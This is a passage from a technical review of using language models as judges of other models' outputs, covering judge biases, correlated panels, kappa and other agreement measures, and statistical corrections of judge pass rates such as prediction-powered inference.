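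Fine-tuned judges also go out of date. Singh and colleagues trained three models to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem, using answers from older models such as Gemma 2 9B. The judges scored between 0.9 and 6.2 points lower on answers from newer models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Retraining on newer answers raised their scores by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so part of the loss came from the old training data, though newer models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. Judges trained on the newer answers remained fairly good at grading the older ones. A fine-tuned judge will therefore probably need retraining when the student or generator changes.

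Prompted judges avoid that drawback, but a newer or larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. Yang and colleagues found no significant gain between successive MiniMax releases on any of four datasets. On one of these, PandaLM, Qwen3-32B was slightly less accurate than Qwen3-1.7B (76.9% against 77.9%).

### Models that return a decision instead of text

The probability models that Lukassen and colleagues tested are called typed decision models. A builder sends the material and a question with a fixed set of options, and the model returns a probability for each option in one pass. Many are language models whose developers replaced the text output. Perplexity Decider, for example, is an open model based on Qwen3.8-27B.

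The main advantage of typed models is price. A typical text-writing judge from 2026 costs 37 times as much as a typed model and takes six times as long. For 100,000 prompts with eight answers each, comparing every pair in both orders takes 5.6 million judgments. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, those judgments would cost about $41,000 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about $110 with Perplexity Decider. On chat questions, the typed models chose the preferred answer 65% to 78% of the time, and the newer text-writing judges did so 72% to 80% of the time. Six of the eight typed models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts.

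However, they are easier to sway. All eight showed order bias, and five were more likely to choose an answer after reading that most people preferred it. The conversion itself can add a bias. Claiming that most people preferred an answer changed 6% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26% of Perplexity Decider's.

Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the order bias and still takes far less compute than a judge that writes text. The probabilities also help to find unreliable verdicts. Irrelevant cues other than tone and a citation on the better answer changed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9. A builder could send the uncertain cases to a stronger judge, but this wouldn't catch the effects of those two cues, which changed even confident verdicts.

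### Why panels disappoint

It seems natural to fix an unreliable judge by adding more judges and taking a vote. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are. If their errors are independent, the probability is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If the judges' errors were independent, the panel would be right 89.6% of the time. But some items are hard for every judge, so judges tend to make errors on the same items. Yang and colleagues model this with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each item has its own probability *q* of being judged correctly. Across items, *q* follows a beta distribution with parameters α = *ps* and β = (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, and *s* = 1/ρ − 1.

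With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, *s* is 1, so α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. On an item with a given *q*, the majority is right with probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 3*q*² − 2*q*³. The average over all items therefore depends on the averages of *q*² and *q*³:

- average of *q*² = (0.8 × 1.8) / (1 × 2) = 0.72
- average of *q*³ = (0.8 × 1.8 × 2.8) / (1 × 2 × 3) = 0.672
- accuracy of the majority = 3 × 0.72 − 2 × 0.672 = 0.816

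With this correlation, when one judge is wrong, another is wrong 60% of the time instead of 20%, so the two extra judges add 1.6 points instead of 9.6. Five judges would reach 82.1%, and an unlimited number only about 83%, because the vote still fails on every item that most judges get wrong.

Real correlations can be higher. When Yang and colleagues polled the same model several times on LLMBar, errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes from Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 points, while those from the beta-binomial model were typically off by 0.8.

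Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, which fits the earlier finding that six strong closed judges were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. A builder should therefore measure how often two judges are wrong on the same items before using both.

Having judges argue before they decide doesn't obviously solve the problem. Yang and colleagues paired weak and strong judges for up to three rounds of rebuttal, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points from the first round to the last. They caution that their software recorded an unreadable first answer as a vote for answer A, and that they didn't log how often this happened. Even after debate, Qwen3-4B paired with the much stronger GLM-5.1 scored 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%.

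## Measuring a judge's agreement with people

A judge can be unaffected by order, length and formatting and still give grades that no knowledgeable person would. To check, a builder has people grade a sample of the items the judge graded and measures how closely the two sets of grades match. The result is easy to misread because 85% agreement can be excellent on one task and mediocre on another.

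### Choosing a measure

Raw agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way, including matches that happen by chance. If a judge and a person both pass most answers, they will agree on most answers even if neither has read them.

Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

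Suppose a judge and a person agree on 85% of items. If they choose between "A wins", "B wins" and "tie", and each uses every label a third of the time, chance agreement is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.78. If they instead choose between pass and fail, and both pass 80% of items, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. In the second case, a judge that passed everything would agree with the person on 80% of items but have a kappa of zero.

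Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It suits samples that have more than two raters or in which each person rated only some of the items. It can also treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5, which ordinary kappa can't.

Rank correlation, such as Spearman's, ignores whether a judge is too generous or too harsh overall. It is therefore enough for a filter that keeps the top 10% of documents, but not for one with a fixed cutoff. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge whose scores are consistently too low. Its correlation with people is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.

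None of these measures shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers agreed with people 88.3% of the time, which works out to a kappa of about 0.74. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted but passed only 3% of those they rejected, so as a filter it would discard some good data but let in little bad data.

### Judging preferences and judging correctness

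The 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. The human raters, mostly graduate students, chose between answers from six models. On the first part of each question, Zheng and colleagues found 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people, and 81% between one person and another. These figures leave out ties, and including them lowers agreement to 66% and 63%.

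The six models also varied widely in quality, which made many of the choices easy. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models that differed greatly in quality. A builder who uses a model to grade pairs of similarly good answers should expect agreement near 70%.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench and collected about 541,000 judgments. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers in subjects such as maths and coding, each labelled with the objectively correct answer. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The table gives kappa for all eight open-weight judges and four of the closed ones. Position bias is the gap between 50% and the share of wins for the answer shown first, when the judge sees every MT-Bench pair in both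 orders.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.038 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.461 | 0.720 | 0.873 | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 0.020 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 | 0.037 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.083 |
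| GLM-5 | 0.442 | 0.596 | 0.838 | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 | 0.045 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.192 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.057 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 | 0.271 | 0.679 | 0.058 |

Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on preferences (MT-Bench) and twentieth on correctness (JudgeBench). Its fifth place means little, because all 21 MT-Bench scores fell between 0.376 and 0.511, each with a margin of error of roughly 0.03. JudgeBench scores ranged more widely, from 0.271 to 0.875. A builder who chose Llama for its MT-Bench rank would get a very poor judge of maths answers.

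Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts of the judges that Norman and colleagues ran several times, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Repeatability alone is no reason to trust a judge, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

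On average, the open-weight judges scored slightly lower than the 13 closed ones on MT-Bench (0.44 against 0.45) and RewardBench (0.79 against 0.82), and further behind on JudgeBench (0.51 against 0.58). Age explains much of the JudgeBench gap. The three oldest open-weight judges, Mixtral, Llama and Qwen, averaged 0.28 on it, while the other five averaged 0.65. Some comparisons are also uneven, because Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 but don't report doing so for gpt-oss or MiniMax M2.7. Kimi's lead over GPT-5.4 is therefore better evidence for open-weight judges than MiniMax's lead is.

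### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that raw agreement greatly overstates how good judges are. They write that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to agreement by chance. But they also describe MT-Bench as having three balanced labels, which would make the kappa 0.78. With those labels, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of only 65%.

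Ties are the likely explanation. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. The implied 65% agreement is almost exactly the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. If ties are excluded and A and B win equally often, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Correcting for chance therefore accounts for about 15 points of the gap, and the other 22 come from comparing two different sets of items.

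RewardBench has no ties, and its results support this explanation. Llama's 89.2% agreement there should give a kappa of 0.78, close to the published 0.77. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues suggest they raise it. Two raters who each pass half the items agree by chance 50% of the time, compared with 68% if they each pass 80%.

Other studies confirm that 85% agreement doesn't correspond to a fixed kappa. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a judge and a person choosing among four labels agreed on 85.0% of items, with a kappa of 0.685. *EVIDENT* (2026) also used four labels and found agreement of 88% to 92%, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.87.

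On MT-Bench, the best judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that experts agreed with each other 66% of the time on a subset of the same data, with a kappa of 0.49, close to the judges' 0.48. The judges' kappa is low mostly because it is hard to choose between two chatbot answers.

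The five-step validation protocol that Norman and colleagues recommend is still useful:

1. Report kappa or alpha next to any raw agreement figure, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair in both orders and measure position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times with sampling turned off and no stored responses, and measure how often it repeats itself.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one for preferences and one for correctness.
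5. If its repeatability is above 0.95, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

The protocol lacks a comparison with how well people agree with each other, which is needed to interpret the 0.48. It also relies on public benchmarks, so a builder should add a sample of their own items. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a judge and a person agree on 85 of 100 items, the true agreement rate is probably between 77% and 91%.

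### How much agreement depends on the task

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models' judgments with people's on 20 datasets. On tasks with categories, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B both averaged a kappa of 0.28. On graded tasks, GPT-4o's rank correlation with people was 0.50 and Llama's was 0.43.

The averages cover a wide range of scores. Llama's kappa was 0.80 on ordinary instruction-following pairs and 0.46 on pairs in which the worse answer looks more attractive. It scored 0.70 on judging whether summaries were faithful to their sources, which is close to the estimated human limit of 0.74. It scored −0.03 on judging the safety of medical answers, but that figure is hard to interpret because models often gave explanations instead of labels, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid responses with random ones.

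On the graded tasks, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. The researchers suggest that non-experts rely more on surface features, and that models may do the same. If so, a builder who checks a judge of medical answers against crowd workers will overestimate how reliable the judge is.

Judges do far better when they have a correct answer to compare with. Han and colleagues tested 54 models on 1,994 answers, each with a reference answer and scores from three experts. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.801. Of the models, 22 of the 43 open-weight ones and 5 of the 11 closed ones came close enough to the experts to reach the top tier. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa, 0.813, although it came last on JudgeBench. With a reference, a judge only has to check whether two answers match, but on JudgeBench it has to work out which one is right.

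A builder can also test a judge by altering answers in ways that should or shouldn't change the grade. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that automates this test and is free under the permissive MIT licence. The software rewrites some answers so that they clearly break the rubric, which should change the verdict, and paraphrases, lengthens, shortens or reformats others, which shouldn't.

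They tested four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. Extra spaces, blank lines and indentation often caused more errors than paraphrasing did. Llama 4 Maverick, the one open-weight judge, tended to be the most reliable and cost far less than the others. But the team used only 10 to 16 items per benchmark. For example, three judges caught 14 of 16 planted violations in agent logs and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers also had to edit 14 of those 16 logs by hand, so the method still needs people. And a judge could pass every test while applying the rubric more harshly than any expert would.

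### When people disagree or make mistakes

People agree almost perfectly on some tasks and much less on others. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), human graders of short factual answers agreed about 98% of the time, so a judge with 85% agreement would be clearly worse than a person. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), people decided whether a chatbot had given in to a user's bad argument. Their kappa with each other was 0.395, and the judge's kappa with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. This comparison used 30 items, but it suggests that the unclear label was a bigger problem than the judge.

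Low agreement among people doesn't always explain a judge's low agreement with them. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares the grades that five judges, including Llama 3.3 70B, and three people gave to the same answers to questions about culture. On the quality of the answers, the judges' agreement with people reached 88% of the agreement among people. On two more subjective rubrics it reached only 58% and 66%, so people shared some standard that the judges didn't apply.

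A judge's accuracy can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. Suppose two people each give the right pass-or-fail label 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. They agree with each other on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. A judge that was always right would agree with each of them 90% of the time, so it would appear to be wrong on 10% of items. If the judge and the people make the same mistakes, such as preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, their agreement makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

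Reviewing the disagreements can help separate these cases. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's verdict. Raters found it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their choice 34% of the time. They may have noticed real mistakes in their own choices, or GPT-4's verdict may have been persuasive. A fairer review would give a new rater both verdicts without saying which came from the model.

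### The alternative annotator test

Instead of asking whether a kappa of 0.5 is high enough, Calderon and colleagues ask whether the judge could take one person's place in a group of raters. Their test has five steps:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same items, usually 50 to 100 chosen at random.
2. The builder sets one person aside, say Anna. On each item, Anna's label gets a score equal to the share of the other people who chose the same label. The judge's label gets a score in the same way.
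3. The builder counts the share of items on which the judge scored at least as high as Anna, and the share on which Anna scored at least as high as the judge. Equal scores count towards both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Anna's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 if the people are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are trained annotators and 0.2 if they are experts.
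5. The builder repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge scores higher than Anna on 15, lower on 20 and the same on 65. The judge then scores at least as high as Anna on 80% of the items, and Anna scores at least as high as the judge on 85%. The difference is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.059. With an allowance of 0.2, the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.2) / 0.059 = −2.5, and the judge wins. With an allowance of 0.1, it is −0.8, and the judge doesn't. So the same labels would let the judge replace an expert but not a crowd worker. That makes sense if cost is the only concern, but mistakes on expert tasks often do more harm, so a builder may want a smaller allowance for them.

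None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on MT-Bench with a plain prompt. Each item had only about two human labels, and the experts often disagreed, so the test had little chance of detecting a good judge. A failed test can mean that the judge is worse than a person or that the evidence is too weak, so these results don't contradict the earlier finding that judges match people on MT-Bench.

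A judge's results can vary within one task. In mental health data used by Calderon and colleagues, four experts rated ten aspects of the emotional support that chatbots gave to LGBTQ teenagers. The experts agreed 69% of the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed the test overall, but two Gemini models and two small open-weight models, from Llama and Mistral, failed. All six did well at rating how sensitive a reply was. They all failed on four of the ten aspects, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of the teenager's situation. A builder could use such a judge to check whether a reply is sensitive, but not whether it would help.

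The original test requires the same people to label all the items, which rarely happens with crowd workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by several of the same researchers, removes that requirement. It draws random items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It computes Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement, and repeats this many times. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, it increases disagreement by less than 10%.

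Across 20 datasets, 18 models passed 71 of 201 tests with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They passed 95 when each model used whichever prompt worked best, but picking the prompt after seeing the results inflates that figure. By the second count, the five main closed models passed 61 of 94 tests, while eight small open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, passed 27 of 94. The study included no large open-weight models, so size may explain the gap. Gemma 3 12B passed 8 of 17, as many as GPT-5.6 Terra.

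People agreed most on a dataset about loneliness, where their alpha was 0.90, but replacing one person with a model lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.61. Passing the test means little when people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when people's alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2. A builder with such data should improve the instructions or the rubric before testing any judge.

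### Items with more than one defensible rating

Raters sometimes disagree because there is no single right answer. A sarcastic reply might seem rude to one reader and friendly to another, and a careful rater may think both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing raters to pick one label can lead a builder to choose the wrong judge.

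Suppose 60 of 100 replies have a clear label and the other 40 could reasonably be called either "toxic" or "not toxic". People who have to pick one label call those 40 "not toxic". One judge gets every clear reply right but calls the ambiguous ones "toxic", so it agrees with people 60% of the time. A second judge calls the ambiguous ones "not toxic" but gets 15 of the clear ones wrong, so it agrees with people 85% of the time. Anyone validating the judges in the usual way, by their agreement with people, would pick the second, although only the first gave every reply a defensible label.

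Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. Common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by methods that allow for ambiguity. They recommend letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it.

The builder still has to decide what to do with ambiguous items. If the filter should keep them, the first judge in the example would wrongly remove 40 replies, even if its labels are defensible. Recording which items are ambiguous lets the builder choose a policy for them and write it into the judge's prompt.

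### Questions the judge can't answer

A judge may also agree with people on average but fail on the hardest questions, where it doesn't know the answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgments, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. When it had to solve the problem before grading, it made this error in 6, often because it copied a mistake from the answers in front of it. When it solved the problem in a separate call and was then given that solution as a reference, the number fell to 3.

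GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when given them on their own, so at least some of its failures came from being misled by the wrong answers rather than from a lack of ability. Having the judge solve the problem in a separate call helps only when its solution is right.

This was a tiny test of a model from 2023, and newer models are much better at maths. The JudgeBench results suggest that the problem persisted at least in weaker judges, but they don't prove the cause, because Norman and colleagues didn't report whether each judge could answer the questions. A builder can check by having the judge answer a few hundred questions with known solutions, then comparing how well it grades the questions it got right with how well it grades those it got wrong. If it grades the second group poorly, those questions need a verifier, a trusted reference answer or a person.

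## Correcting a judge's scores with a small human-labelled sample

Builders often need to know what share of a batch is good, such as the share of a generator's answers that are correct. The share that a judge passes is usually a biased estimate, even if the judge agrees well with people. A few hundred human labels can remove the bias, but the judge saves less human work than one might expect.

### Why the raw pass rate is wrong

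Suppose a generator writes 10,000 answers and the judge passes 4,000 of them, or 40%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9, so it passes 90% of good answers, and a specificity of 0.8, so it rejects 80% of bad ones. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge passes 0.9 of that share and, by mistake, 0.2 of the rest:

0.4 = 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ)

This gives θ = 0.2 / 0.7, or 28.6%. The general solution is

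true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes this formula from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. The formula requires a judge that does better than chance, which keeps the denominator above zero.

The two kinds of mistake cancel out only when the true share of good answers is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 66.7%. This judge overstates the share when it is below that level and understates it when it is above. A batch that is 90% good would get a pass rate of 83%. Real improvements also look smaller than they are, because a 10-point rise in the true share raises the pass rate by only 7 points.

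A judge that usually agrees with people can still have a large bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with 85% agreement can give a pass rate up to 15 points too high or too low. The judge in the example agrees with people on 83% of answers, and its pass rate is 11.4 points too high.

### The correction doesn't clean the dataset

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
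|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 2,571 | 1,429 | 4,000 |
| Judge rejects | 286 | 5,714 | 6,000 |
| Total | 2,857 | 7,143 | 10,000 |

Of the 4,000 answers that passed, 1,429 (36%) are bad. The formula gives a good estimate of that number but doesn't identify which answers are bad, so a student model trained on the 4,000 still learns from all the bad ones.

Removing the bad answers that the judge passed requires a better judge, a stricter cutoff or a second check. In a batch with this many bad answers, specificity matters most. Raising it to 0.95 would cut the bad share of the passed answers to 12%, while raising sensitivity to 1 would only cut it to 33%. A better generator also helps: if 90% of its answers were good, only 2.4% of those the original judge passed would be bad.

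### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose they come from 200 randomly chosen answers that people labelled, 57 of them good and 143 bad. Lee and colleagues use a variance that counts the uncertainty from both the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

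Here *p* is the pass rate on *n* answers, *q*₀ is the specificity measured on *m*₀ bad answers, and *q*₁ is the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ good ones. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 21% to 36%. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to the counts used to calculate each error rate, which changes little here. An interval based on the raw pass rate alone would run from 39% to 41% and exclude the true rate.

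Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 79% of the variance in this example, and the 10,000 verdicts account for 3%, so having the judge grade another million answers would barely reduce it.

The 200 human labels alone give an estimate of the share of good answers with a margin of ±6.3 points. The corrected estimate has a wider margin of ±7.5 points, so the builder would do better to ignore the judge. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that both must be above about 0.85 for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the human labels alone. When both are 0.9, it is more precise if the true share of good answers is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

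### Prediction-powered inference

The simple correction uses the labelled answers only to measure the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses what they show directly about the share of good answers. It starts from the people's pass rate on the labelled sample and adjusts it if the judge's verdicts suggest that the sample was unusually good or bad:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the batch − judge's rate on the sample)

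The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. With λ = 1, PPI takes the judge's pass rate on the batch and subtracts the judge's average error on the sample. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, which is about 0.58 here. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to people's, λ is near zero and the human estimate barely changes.

The table compares the methods on the example, with people labelling answers at random.

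| Method | Margin with 200 labels | Labels for a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple correction | ±7.5 points | 475 |
| Human labels alone | ±6.3 points | 315 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | ±5.6 points | 255 |
| PPI with the best λ | ±4.8 points | 185 |

PPI with the best λ is better if people have labelled a random sample of the batch being graded. The simple correction has an advantage when the labels come from an earlier batch. Suppose the same generator then gets easier prompts and 50% of its answers are good. The judge passes 55%, and the simple correction gives (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 50%. PPI with the old labels gives 44% with λ = 1 and about 37% with the best λ, because it assumes that the old sample represents the new batch. The simple correction assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

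### Why the judge can at most double the value of human labels

In the example, 200 labels with PPI are as useful as about 340 without it. Dorner and colleagues ask how large this gain can be. In their setting, each answer's true score and judge's score are both either 0 or 1. The builder has *n* randomly drawn answers with both scores, plus a separate random sample with only the judge's scores. Let *b* be the evaluated model's true average score and *a* the share of answers on which the judge's score matches the true one.

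Their theorem states that if 0.5 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*, no unbiased estimate of *b* from these data can have less than half the variance of the plain average of the *n* true scores. This holds however many answers the judge scores. An unbiased estimate is right on average, whatever the true rate and the judge's error rates. So when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, an unbiased correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision.

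The proof has two steps. The first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that PPI with the best λ is optimal. It also shows that PPI multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. In the example, ρ² is 0.42, so the judge can make each label count as at most 1.71 labels.

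The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when *a* ≤ *b*. Suppose a model gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The most informative judge with that many mistakes rejects all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones. Only half of its rejections are right, and people still have to check which ones. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is as useful as 1.8 labels without the judge. As the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy, this factor approaches 2.

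Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible factor on real benchmarks:

- On MMLU, it stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.
- On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it.
- On TruthfulQA, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model they tried judged the weakest.

In the earlier PPI studies reviewed, the gains rarely exceeded 50%. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the choice of model.

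The limit rises when the judge is stronger than the model. If both are right at least half the time and the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the model, with ε below 1, the limit is 2/ε. A judge with half the model's errors could make each human label worth up to four, and one with a tenth of the errors could make it worth up to twenty. A strong judge may still fall well short of these limits. The judge in the example is far more accurate than the generator but doesn't reach a factor of 2.

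Judging can also be easier than answering, for example when the judge has a trusted reference answer. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass-or-fail verdicts helped in every comparison on MMLU. When Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, this raised the factor to slightly above 2.

### Error rates measured on another model's answers

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested a shortcut for the simple correction, which is to measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to every model. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

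| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI with each model's own labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

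The raw pass rates wrongly put Qwen ahead of Gemma, and correcting them with Qwen's error rates made its false lead much larger. Mistral Large, the judge, had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's error rates to both models therefore attributed too much of Gemma's low pass rate to bad answers. PPI correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

When a builder uses old error rates on a new model, the bias in the corrected rate is

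[θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

Suppose the builder in the example switches to a generator whose bad answers are more convincing, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The true rate is still 28.6%, but the judge now passes 47.1%. The correction, which still assumes 0.8, gives 38.8%, and the builder can't detect the error from the verdicts alone.

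Fiedler's findings are therefore compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. Reusing error rates is safe if only the share of good answers has changed, but a new generator can also change how often the judge makes mistakes. The builder can measure the error rates on both models and compare them, though this loses much of the saving from reuse and may miss a difference. In Fiedler's maths test, neither judge showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two models, yet the shared correction put Qwen clearly ahead when Gemma was actually ahead by 0.3 points.

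### Weak judges

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator.

The judge in the example has a J of 0.7. If the builder overestimates its specificity by 3 percentage points, the corrected rate rises from 28.6% to 31.5%. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, J is only 0.1, and the same mistake raises the corrected rate from 28.6% to 45%.

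Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when judging Gemma's biology answers. Even with error rates measured on Gemma's own answers, the 95% interval for Gemma's corrected accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. PPI's estimates worsen more gradually as J falls, because λ shrinks too and the estimate relies more on the human labels. But Fiedler advises more caution about every estimate when J is low, even after a change of method.

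### What the verdicts alone can't reveal

A pass rate depends on three unknowns, the share of answers that are good and the rates at which the judge passes good and bad answers. A pass rate of 40% could come from a batch that is 28.6% good with the judge in the example, or a batch that is 40% good with a perfect judge. It could also come from a batch that is 60% good with a judge that passes 60% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. More verdicts would measure the pass rate more precisely but wouldn't help distinguish these cases, so statisticians call the three unknowns unidentifiable from the pass rate alone.

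The length correction that can't distinguish real quality from a judge's preference for long answers has the same problem. Xu and colleagues also measured how much outside information helps. On one part of LLMBar where the worse answer looks attractive, using human labels to fit a correction for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human verdicts from 58% to 86%. The correction made almost no difference on ordinary pairs.

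Answer length can also affect the simple correction. A judge's sensitivity is an average over short and long answers, so it can change when a new batch has a larger share of long ones, even if the judge grades each kind as before. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's scores, and then combining the results.

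### Bounding the judge's error rates

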